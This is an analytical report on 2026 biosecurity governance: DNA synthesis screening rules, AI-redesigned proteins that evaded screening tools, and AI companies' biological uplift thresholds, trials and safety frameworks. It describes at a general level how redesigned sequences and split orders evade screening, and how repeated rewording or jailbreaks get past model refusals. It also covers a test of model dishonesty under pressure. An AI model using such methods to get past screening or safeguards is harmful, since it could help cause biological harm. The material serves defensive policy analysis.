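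Screening software usually looks for the known sequence that most resembles the ordered DNA. If the best match is a sequence of concern, the company holds the order for review. Otherwise the order goes ahead. The software also translates the DNA into the protein it codes for and compares that, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes that the risk also depends on who is ordering and why, so companies check the customer too.

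Screening needs a minimum length because short sequences occur everywhere. There are $4^n$ possible DNA sequences of length $n$, so in a random genome of $G$ letters a given sequence appears about

$$\frac{G}{4^n}$$

times. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so a given 10-letter sequence would appear nearly 3,000 times by chance. A 50-letter sequence would almost certainly not appear at all. Real genomes are not random, however. Harmless organisms share many genes with their dangerous relatives, and the shorter a match is, the less it reveals about which of them it came from.

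Screening works consistently when companies apply the same definition of a "sequence of concern". *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird et al., 2025) describes a blind test, based on current recommendations, that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent to screening developers. Every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern, and the remaining disagreements came partly from different definitions of the term.

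### The rules in 2026

The US government's first screening guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary. In 2024 the government introduced a framework that made screening a condition of federal research funding, with a minimum length of 200 nucleotides that was due to fall to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework, which left the future of screening uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

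The replacement policy arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

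Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that NIST will now test the screening tools and maintain the list of sequences of concern. Most AI company frameworks have no outside body that both defines the threshold and checks whether the test works. The policy also covers new benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. These machines must not run any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. The screening minimum is 50 nucleotides, a tenth of the 500-nucleotide limit for exporting such machines.

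The policy's biggest gap is that it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening, and in June researchers and former White House officials called for mandatory rules (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of a news story in *Science*, reports other objections from experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that a buyer could spread orders for short pieces across several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubted whether NIST would get enough money for the work.

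Other governments are also moving toward synthesis screening. Britain issued guidance in 2024, the European Commission proposed binding rules in 2025, and New Zealand has its own initiative. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American requirements could spread screening faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

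### The test with redesigned proteins

All these rules assume that a dangerous sequence will look like one already in the database. AI protein design tools weaken this assumption because they can propose a protein with nearly the same shape as a natural one but a quite different sequence. To test how much this mattered, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used openly available software to redesign 72 proteins of concern. They produced more than 70,000 variants on a computer and ran them through four screening tools that DNA suppliers use.

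Thousands of variants passed undetected. The researchers, who included developers of the tools, then updated the software, after which the tools caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work like the originals. The researchers used computed structures to predict which variants would work and did not make any of them, so the study shows a weakness in screening but not that anyone could have obtained a working toxin this way.

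Later laboratory work with harmless proteins was somewhat reassuring, as it suggested that the design tools tested may not be able to change a protein enough to evade updated screening software while keeping it functional. A follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026), examined short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two of the four screening tools detected them reliably down to about 50 nucleotides, and newer versions of the other two improved.

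But performance at that length still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The follow-up also concluded that current screening would fail against working proteins with almost no resemblance to natural ones. As of July 2026, design tools mostly could not produce such proteins, because of limits in the software rather than in biology.

### Screening by function

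The obvious alternative is to regulate sequences by what they would do. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues that the British, American, European and New Zealand approaches share a flaw, since a harmful construct need not contain any pathogen's sequence. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues similarly about cells that scientists assemble from parts. Such a cell may not belong to any species, so she favours rules based on its properties and intended use.

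*Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) describes how function-based screening could work. A protein of 75 amino acids has $20^{75}$, or about $4 \times 10^{97}$, possible sequences, but very few of them do anything useful. Even for a simple task such as binding to another molecule, the share may be below one in $10^{11}$, because the protein has to fold stably and put the right parts in the right places. Abel and colleagues argue that these constraints produce patterns that an AI model can learn, even in sequences that do not look alike.

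They propose screening tools that rule out particular harmful functions, which is easier than building a model that can explain every protein. They would start with toxins, whose workings scientists understand comparatively well, and train a small model for each type. An order would go to a human reviewer if the model rated the harmful function as likely or could not confidently exclude it. Screening would still include matching orders against known sequences.

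Function-based screening could also reduce false alarms, because many genes of listed organisms are harmless. But extending the definition beyond listed organisms can produce more flags. Gemler and colleagues (2024), in *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening Regulatory and Guidance Documentation*, found that adding threatening sequences from outside the US list of controlled agents raised the number of flags 4.5-fold in their data. Suppose a hypothetical supplier receives a million sequences a year, ten of them dangerous. If its software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers must check about 10,000 flags to find those ten. A 4.5-fold increase would raise that to about 45,000.

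The more basic objection is that the threshold itself would become uncertain. A customer can look up whether a virus is on a list, but a model that predicts function produces a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off. If a review costs $R$, a missed order causes harm $H$ and reviewers always recognise a dangerous order, then it is worth reviewing any order whose probability $p$ of being dangerous satisfies

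$$p > \frac{R}{H}.$$

With a review cost of $100 and a harm $H$ of $10 million, the cut-off probability is one in 100,000. Two suppliers could reasonably reach opposite decisions on the same order, because experts could disagree about $H$ by a factor of a thousand and nobody could easily check whether a model's estimate of one in 100,000 should have been one in 10,000.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Experts have not agreed which functions should trigger a flag, and the models learn mostly from natural proteins, so their errors on artificial ones are poorly understood. Short sequences also contain little information about function. The training data are themselves hazardous because they show which changes leave a toxin working. The proposed remedy is to let only vetted developers see the data, while suppliers receive a finished model or send orders to a screening service. As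 of July 2026, no function-predicting tool was ready for routine use.

Vague wording has raised concerns in a neighbouring field. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared the wording of the US government's 2026 policy would make it less clear which studies could get funding. Function is probably best used as a second check that sends doubtful orders to a person, with clear cases still decided by the list of names. A wrong prediction would then delay an order instead of causing it to be refused.

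### Controlling design software and its data

Some proposals would apply controls earlier, to the AI tools that design proteins and genomes or to the data used to train them. In the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat both as parts of prevention, alongside DNA screening. The case for controlling the tools is that screening catches a dangerous design only if someone orders it from a supplier that screens, while a control on the software would work even without such a supplier.

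Deciding which software to control is difficult. A program that designs proteins to bind to human cells is useful for medicine but could also be used to design a toxin, and no accepted test separates the two uses. Many of the leading tools are also free to download. The Australia Group's existing software entry would not cover them because it applies only to software for DNA synthesisers and exempts anything in the public domain. General chatbots raise a different problem, which AI companies address by assessing how much a model helps someone make a weapon.

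Training data are at least partly easier to specify, because a developer can exclude viruses by the hosts they infect, as Evo 2's developer did. In 2026 Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Science* that governments restrict a narrow class of new pathogen data and leave most biological data open. The most sensitive data would be measurements of how changes to a pathogen affect its behaviour, so someone would again have to judge function, before knowing what a model could learn from the results. Restrictions would also slow work on vaccines and would not cover data already published.

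Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a proof of concept, puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. The method does not assess how dangerous a protein is, but a DNA supplier could use the mark to tell which tool a design came from and give it the appropriate scrutiny. A missing mark would prove little, because someone with bad intentions could choose a design tool that does not add one.

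## Biological weapons help from AI: thresholds by uplift

Lists of pathogens don't cover chatbots, and the danger of a chatbot that answers biology questions depends on who is asking. AI companies therefore set their biological thresholds by uplift, or how much the model helps. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that most companies use slight variations on one definition: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. These variations can determine whether a given model crosses the threshold.

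### Who gets help, and with what

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two similar thresholds, called High and Critical. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a single threshold.

| Threshold | Whose ability | To do what | Scale of harm | Compared with |
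|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Design and deploy a new weapon without a world-leading specialist | At least comparable to COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |
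| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model working alone with laboratory tools | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete all the engineering without people | Possibly millions of deaths | Tools available in 2021, under the framework's general criteria |
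| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Carry out a set of reference scenarios | Severe additional expected harm | A world without generative AI |

OpenAI's High threshold concerns help with creating a threat, while Anthropic's threshold for known weapons requires help with both creating and deploying them. A model that helped novices with production but not release could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

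The scale of harm is less exact than it looks, because OpenAI uses almost the same description of help to novices for two different levels of harm. The *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law, starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. These levels differ at least twentyfold, and neither document explains how a tester would tell which one a given amount of help leads to.

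Unlike the other thresholds, Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold depends on whether the model can replace a scarce specialist. The company has in mind a team with millions of dollars that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred such people. This criterion is easier to picture than "significantly help", but nobody can test it directly, since a realistic test would mean designing a novel weapon. Testers have to rely on safer tasks that need similar skills.

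### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

Let $p_0$ be the share of people who succeed at a task without the model and $p_1$ the share who succeed with it. Uplift can then be a ratio or a difference:

$$U_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad U_{\text{diff}} = p_1 - p_0.$$

The ratio and the difference can rank models in opposite orders. If one model raises success at a task from 0.1% to 0.5%, the ratio is 5 and the difference is 0.4 percentage points. If another raises success at a different task from 40% to 60%, the ratio is only 1.5 but the difference is 20 points. Estimating harm requires the difference and a guess at how many people would try, because multiplying them gives the expected number of added successes.

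Ratios are convenient when a task has several stages. If someone must complete every stage, and success at one stage does not affect the chance at the next, the overall probability is the product of the stage probabilities, so the ratios multiply too. Suppose a task has five stages and a model raises success at each from 50% to 60%. Then

$$U_{\text{ratio}} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.5}\right)^5 \approx 2.5,$$

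and overall success rises from about 3% to about 8%. Modest help everywhere adds up to a good deal. The same arithmetic also limits what a model can do if it helps with some stages only. A stage where success stays at 1% keeps overall success below 1%, however good the model is at the other four.

### The baseline

OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Google's baseline moves, because a world without generative AI would still have gained five years of published research, instructional videos and cheaper laboratory services. Anthropic's baseline is fixed at 2023, so it includes capable chatbots such as GPT-4, but the company applies it only to novel weapons. For known weapons, the baseline in its first policy, from 2023, was search engines and textbooks, but the current threshold has no stated baseline.

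An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task with a new model:

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 4% | 5.0 | 16 points |
| Present day without generative AI | 6% | 3.3 | 14 points |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 8% | 2.5 | 12 points |

If a company regards a threefold increase as significant, the model crosses the threshold under the first two baselines but not the third, even though the model and the people are the same in every row. The difference in percentage points changes much less, so a company that used it would be less likely to reach a different verdict by choosing another baseline.

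If a company compared each model only with its predecessor, a series of small steps could take its models from harmless to dangerous without any one step looking significant. A fixed baseline, such as 2021, avoids this problem because it measures the total change.

Nobody can now run a proper trial against OpenAI's 2021 baseline, because search engines answer questions with AI-written summaries and chatbots have written many ordinary web pages. A control group with normal internet access therefore gets more help than OpenAI's definition allows, and the trial understates uplift. Researchers can forbid AI tools and block the summaries, but that brings the control group closer to Google's baseline than to OpenAI's. Anthropic's baseline is in principle easier to reproduce if someone can still run the models of 2023, though Anthropic has withdrawn its own from public use.

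### Anthropic's planning trial

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people without expert knowledge had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, while the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards, and each group had eight to ten members. Anthropic paid participants for good performance, and graders from the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed scheme.

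The control group averaged 25%, give or take 13 points. People with Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller of two new models, averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, also give or take 13 points. Anthropic reported uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It had estimated beforehand that total uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk and that 2.8 times or less would add little.

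The result for Opus 4 was below 2.8, but the groups were too small for that to be reassuring. If chance had moved both averages by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that runs from almost no danger to a great deal.

The control group's score also limited the ratio the trial could have found. With that score at 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of 4, so no model could have reached 5 in this trial on its own. The maximum ratio falls as the control group's score rises.

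The rise from 25% to 63% means that the plans covered much more of what the graders wanted to see. The ratio of 2.53 does not measure how much likelier those people were to obtain a weapon, since someone whose plan covers nine of ten points may still fail completely because of the tenth.

Anthropic ran a harder trial for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, in which participants wrote laboratory protocols. Those who used Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those who used earlier models. But their protocols would still have failed because of the errors that remained.

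### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the AI models of the time. The participants attempted five tasks, some of which together made up a complete workflow. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

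Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference in any single task was statistically significant. The group with AI did slightly better in four of the five tasks, with the largest gap at 69% against 55%, and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

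Written tasks produced very different results in the same year. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

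There are several reasons why the results could diverge so much:

- A written answer needs the right information, which a model can supply directly. At the bench, a person has to handle equipment, notice that something looks wrong and repeat a step until it works.
- Mistakes accumulate. A reader can mark the fourth step of a plan as correct even if the third is wrong, but an experiment that fails at the third step has no fourth.
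- Novices may not know what to ask. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than people using them, so the users were leaving some of the available help unused.

The last point, more than the others, limits how long the laboratory result will hold. People get better at using AI, and newer models need less skilful questioning. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and it would be a mistake to apply their result to the far more capable models of late 2026 without a new trial. Practical skill at the bench will probably change more slowly, because it depends on the person's hands as well as on the advice.

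### How many people a trial needs

A trial can also miss an effect simply because too few people took part. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. They also want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2},$$

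where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. To tell a success rate of 5% from one of 10%,

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{0.0475 + 0.09}{0.0025} \approx 430.$$

The trial would need about 860 novices, laboratory space for all of them and several weeks of their time. Other cases follow from the same formula:

| Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
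| 5% | 25% | 5 | about 46 |
| 5% | 15% | 3 | about 140 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | about 430 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 1.5 | about 1,470 |
| 1% | 2% | 2 | about 2,300 |

With about 76 people in each group, Hong and colleagues had about a one in five chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10%. Their control group achieved 6.6%, and they could have reliably detected an increase from that level only if it reached at least about 22%.

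By the standard approximation, the trial's 95% range for the ratio on the core workflow is about 0.2 to 2.8, and the range for the difference is a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6. The range for the difference supports the conclusion that the models of 2025 did not turn a large share of novices into competent laboratory workers. However, the range for the ratio is too wide to exclude the possibility that they nearly tripled a small chance of success, and even a small chance matters for a catastrophic weapon.

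This is why companies often grade plans instead of counting successes. Grades provide information about every participant, including those who fail, so a group of ten can be enough to detect a large effect. However, they measure the danger less directly than success counts do.

### How the design of a trial can hide uplift

A company that wanted to find little uplift could do so without falsifying anything, most easily through its choice of participants. If they are too inexperienced, almost everyone fails with or without the model. If they are experts, they may already know most of what the model can provide. OpenAI's first large study, published in January 2024, had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, and neither result was statistically significant. If the difference between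 the groups was real, a trial with only students would have missed most of the effect.

A two-day trial ends before anyone meets the problems that stop real projects, while an attacker might work for a year. It is hard to predict which way the trial's short length biases the result, because with more time the people with AI might pull further ahead, or those without it might find the same information by themselves.

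Letting the control group use last year's chatbot will also make the new model seem to add less, because the group will do better. This comparison is reasonable for measuring what one more release changes, but it does not show whether the model crosses a threshold defined against a 2021 baseline.

Most of these choices also have honest explanations. Companies recruit novices because their thresholds are about novices, and they keep trials short because long ones are expensive and delay a release. An outsider can rarely tell a convenient choice from a necessary one. Registering the design in advance, as Hong and colleagues did, helps because the researchers commit to the participants, duration and measure before they know which choice would give the result they prefer.

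### Acting without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These include classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous exchanges), rewards for people who find ways round them, and tighter security for the model's weights. The company said it had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for known weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had done for every earlier model.

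This followed from a change to the burden of proof. According to the changelog in Anthropic's policy, the company had since October 2024 required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold, instead of a fixed set of tests. An inconclusive trial therefore counted against the model. An uplift of 2.53, measured in small groups and close to 2.8, was not enough to make that case.

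OpenAI reached the same position two months later. In June its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had said that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High (Fortune, 2025). In July it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and use a computer, and treated it as High, although it acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 says that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they did, even without direct evidence.

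Google DeepMind uses an early-warning level below its threshold. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach that level, and added safeguards as a precaution. In November it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold itself.

The case for acting on suspicion is the same as for reviewing a doubtful DNA order, since the burden of a safeguard is small compared with the possible harm. That burden falls mainly on legitimate biologists, whose questions a classifier may block. The company can relax safeguards that prove unnecessary, but it cannot retrieve instructions that an attacker already has.

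The same standard would be much more disruptive at the next level, Critical, because OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model that merely might be Critical could therefore stop the company's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) treats the two levels differently. The model scored above the company's guide levels on three of four tests for High, so the company treated it as High as a precaution. The company also had four tests for Critical, three of them new, with provisional guide levels. The model did not reach any of those levels, so the company concluded that Critical safeguards were unnecessary. Low scores on a few tests are weaker evidence than an affirmative case that the model is far from the Critical threshold, though the model did fall well short on most of them.

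OpenAI has continued to rate its leading models as High. In August 2026 the rating covered the models behind a ChatGPT update that included a new default for free users, according to OpenAI's system card. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the rating covered both GPT-6.2 models in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change" in biological ability.

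More than a year after the first precautionary decision, the question behind it is still open. OpenAI still says further laboratory uplift studies might change its view that Astra should count as High. But a company that has already built the safeguards has less reason to pay for a trial with hundreds of people, because a positive result would only justify what it already does. The High label also covers models that differ greatly in general ability, so it no longer helps outsiders tell which of them is more dangerous.

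In practice, the focus shifts to whether the safeguards work. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external classifiers turned off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout.

### Rewording near the line

Anthropic has changed its threshold for the most serious biological and chemical weapons twice since introducing it:

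| Version | Who gets help | What the model does | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantially improves their ability to develop weapons | Not specified |
| February 2026 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Significantly helps them make and deploy weapons | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | Well-resourced teams with recent PhDs | Replaces a scarce specialist from design to deployment | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

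The May change lowered the scale of harm required to meet the threshold, so a model that could help cause another pandemic like COVID-19 now qualifies. But it also raised the amount of help required. A model that made an expert team much faster without substituting for a specialist the team lacked might have crossed the February threshold but would not cross the present one. Which effect is larger depends on whether models become good assistants before they become good substitutes, and experience in other fields suggests that they do.

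The timing invites suspicion, because Anthropic rewrote the February threshold seven weeks after judging, in April 2026, that Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, did not reach it. Anthropic (2026) explains the revision in a single clause, as a way "to better track the threat model of concern". That may well be true. "Significantly help" is vague, and any good reference work gives an expert team some help, so the old wording could have triggered safeguards for a model that made little difference. But an outsider cannot check this from one clause. The company could have made the change easier to trust by assessing the same model under both wordings and publishing the two results.

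Anthropic had explained an earlier change more fully. On 14 May 2025, eight days before ASL-3 took effect, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working under pressure from a state. It argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any question) than from theft. In its view, the few employees able to steal the weights hardly affected that risk. The argument is specific enough to dispute, for example by pointing out that a thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model. The change did not move the threshold, but it reduced the security Anthropic needed on reaching it.

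OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, three months before it first treated a model as High for biology. It dropped the levels below High because they had played no part in its decisions. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a category without thresholds, on the grounds that much of the necessary expertise is classified and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. The second reason concerns the difficulty of measuring the danger and gives little indication of its size. Export control officials apply a similar test when they leave an item off a list because nobody can specify it clearly.

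The safeguards required after a model crosses a threshold can also change. Until 2026, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if careful developers paused, less careful ones would set the pace of development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, notes that the company still promises at least ASL-3 protections at both biological and chemical thresholds, regardless of competitors. For novel weapons, it also promises to extend those protections to more kinds of use and to advise governments on the most worrying routes to a weapon. For the industry, it recommends considerably stricter safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably.

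## Test scores as thresholds

A developer can put thousands of test questions to a model in a few hours, but a trial with human participants takes weeks and may be too small to give a conclusive result. Most companies define their thresholds in words and treat test scores as one piece of evidence about whether a model has reached them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight earned 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds.

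Two companies wrote test scores into their policies. xAI limited how often its models could answer restricted questions or behave dishonestly in tests, but had dropped these numerical limits by mid-2026. Magic, which builds coding models, set a trigger at 50% on a programming test, and other companies' models exceeded that score within a few months.

### xAI's numerical limits

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February of that year, listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill. The limits were placeholders, each written as "X%" with an example:

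| Benchmark | Task | Example limit | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Practical laboratory questions, some with images | 15% | Experts 22.1%, best models 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing an altered laboratory protocol | 50% | Experts 79% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a protocol | 20% | Experts 38.4% |
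| Cybench | Professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | Leading model 35% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Multiple-choice questions on hacking | 50% | GPT-4 55.3% |

GPT-4, a model from 2023, would have exceeded both WMDP limits. These limits make sense only if xAI meant to test its models with their safeguards on, so that a model able to answer correctly could still score low by refusing. Under the draft, safeguards are adequate only if the scores stay within the limits, which fits this reading.

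xAI promised a new version within three months and took six. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, kept most of the tests but gave no limits for them. It set two other limits as conditions for releasing a model:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions from an internal set on biology and chemistry, which xAI developed with SecureBio.
- It must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie.

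xAI's filters are supposed to block some topics drawn from export control, including producing any pathogen on the Australia Group's list and getting around the controls on biological equipment.

| Version | Tests of dangerous ability | Restricted questions answered | Dishonesty on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Example limits for six tests | No limit | Example limit of 50% |
| August 2025 | Four tests named, no limits | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 2 |
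| December 2025 | Four tests named, no limits | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 2 |
| June 2026 | No tests named | No limit | No limit |

The December version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), repeated a plan to add limits for other benchmarks. The current version, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), removed the existing limits instead. xAI now weighs each risk against "risk tiers" that it does not specify, and bases its final decision on an "overall judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were.

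There is a reasonable case for this change, since the two numbers covered very little of what could go wrong, and a company that follows them mechanically may release a model that its own experts find worrying. The new version also provides for a safety margin and checks by human experts. But an overall judgment, unlike the 1 in 20 threshold, gives outsiders nothing to compare a published result with. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that several leading companies, including xAI, had published fuller frameworks that still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

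### Limits on behaviour

xAI's two limits measured how well a model's safeguards worked, so neither was a capability threshold. A model that knew how to make every pathogen on the Australia Group's list would pass if it refused 96% of the questions, while a harmless model would fail if it answered 10% of them with nonsense. Requiring safeguards whatever a model can do avoids the difficulty of proving that it is dangerous, but safety then depends on whether the safeguards work against someone trying to defeat them.

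A rate of 1 in 20 is weak protection against persistence. If each rewording of a question has an independent chance $a$ of getting an answer, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-a)^n.$$

If a model answers a harmful question with probability $a = 0.05$ on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one answer in 20 attempts is about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse some questions however the user phrases them, while a good jailbreak may get an answer nearly every time. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, points out that xAI never specified whether its limit on the answer rate applied with or without jailbreaks. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives response rates for harmful questions, including some measured with the refusal policy written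 into the model's instructions.

The MASK limit was looser still, since a model could lie in 49% of the cases and pass. When xAI released its coding model Grok Code Fast 1, it judged that the MASK results were not a serious concern because it expected few people to use the model as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the limit had no exception for coding models. One advantage of a numeric limit is that it makes such exceptions visible, but it did not stop xAI from making one.

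Thresholds for safeguards are still worth having. Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 10% for measurable thresholds, and gave a jailbreak success rate below 1% as an example of what was missing. Such a threshold would need to specify the method of attack and the amount of effort, because almost any safeguard looks strong if nobody tries hard to break it.

### Magic's coding trigger

Magic had published its policy by August 2024, when METR mentioned it in a first comparison of company frameworks. The policy set a threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test that collects new problems from programming contests. If a Magic model exceeded that score, the company would add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and safeguards to its policy before developing the model much further or releasing it. According to METR, the safeguards Magic had in mind included training the model to refuse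 harmful requests and monitoring its output.

Magic used the 50% score as a filter, like the compute thresholds in European and Californian law, and did not claim that a model became dangerous at that score. In mid-2024, 50% was roughly what the best models scored. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), a paper on a Chinese coding model, reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored highest among the models it compared, at 45.7%.

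That comparison used 226 problems, of which 82 were easy, 87 medium and 57 hard. A model that solved all the easy problems and 32 of the medium ones would score

$$\frac{82+32}{226} \approx 50.4\%$$

and cross Magic's line without solving a single hard problem. GPT-4 Turbo already solved about 31 of the medium ones, so it mainly needed to stop failing easy ones.

OpenAI released o1-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek later measured its score at 53.8%, and DeepSeek's own openly published model, R1, scored 65.9% in January 2025. By March 2026, *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) listed scores above 80% for several open models on a newer set of problems, and 66.3% for one with only 14 billion parameters. METR was still quoting the 50% trigger in December 2025.

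A model that crosses 50% today may be far from the frontier, so the trigger now mostly produces false alarms. Magic also promised to run tests before releasing any model that exceeded the best coding performance at the time. This second trigger rises as the best models improve, so it stays selective, but it would miss a dangerous model that was second best.

### Scores that start an investigation

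Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats test scores as less conclusive. The company defines its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, in words. It sets a lower "alert threshold" for each one, based on test results, expert opinion and other information. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company investigates how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response, usually safeguards. But if the model is far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the company may raise the alert threshold instead.

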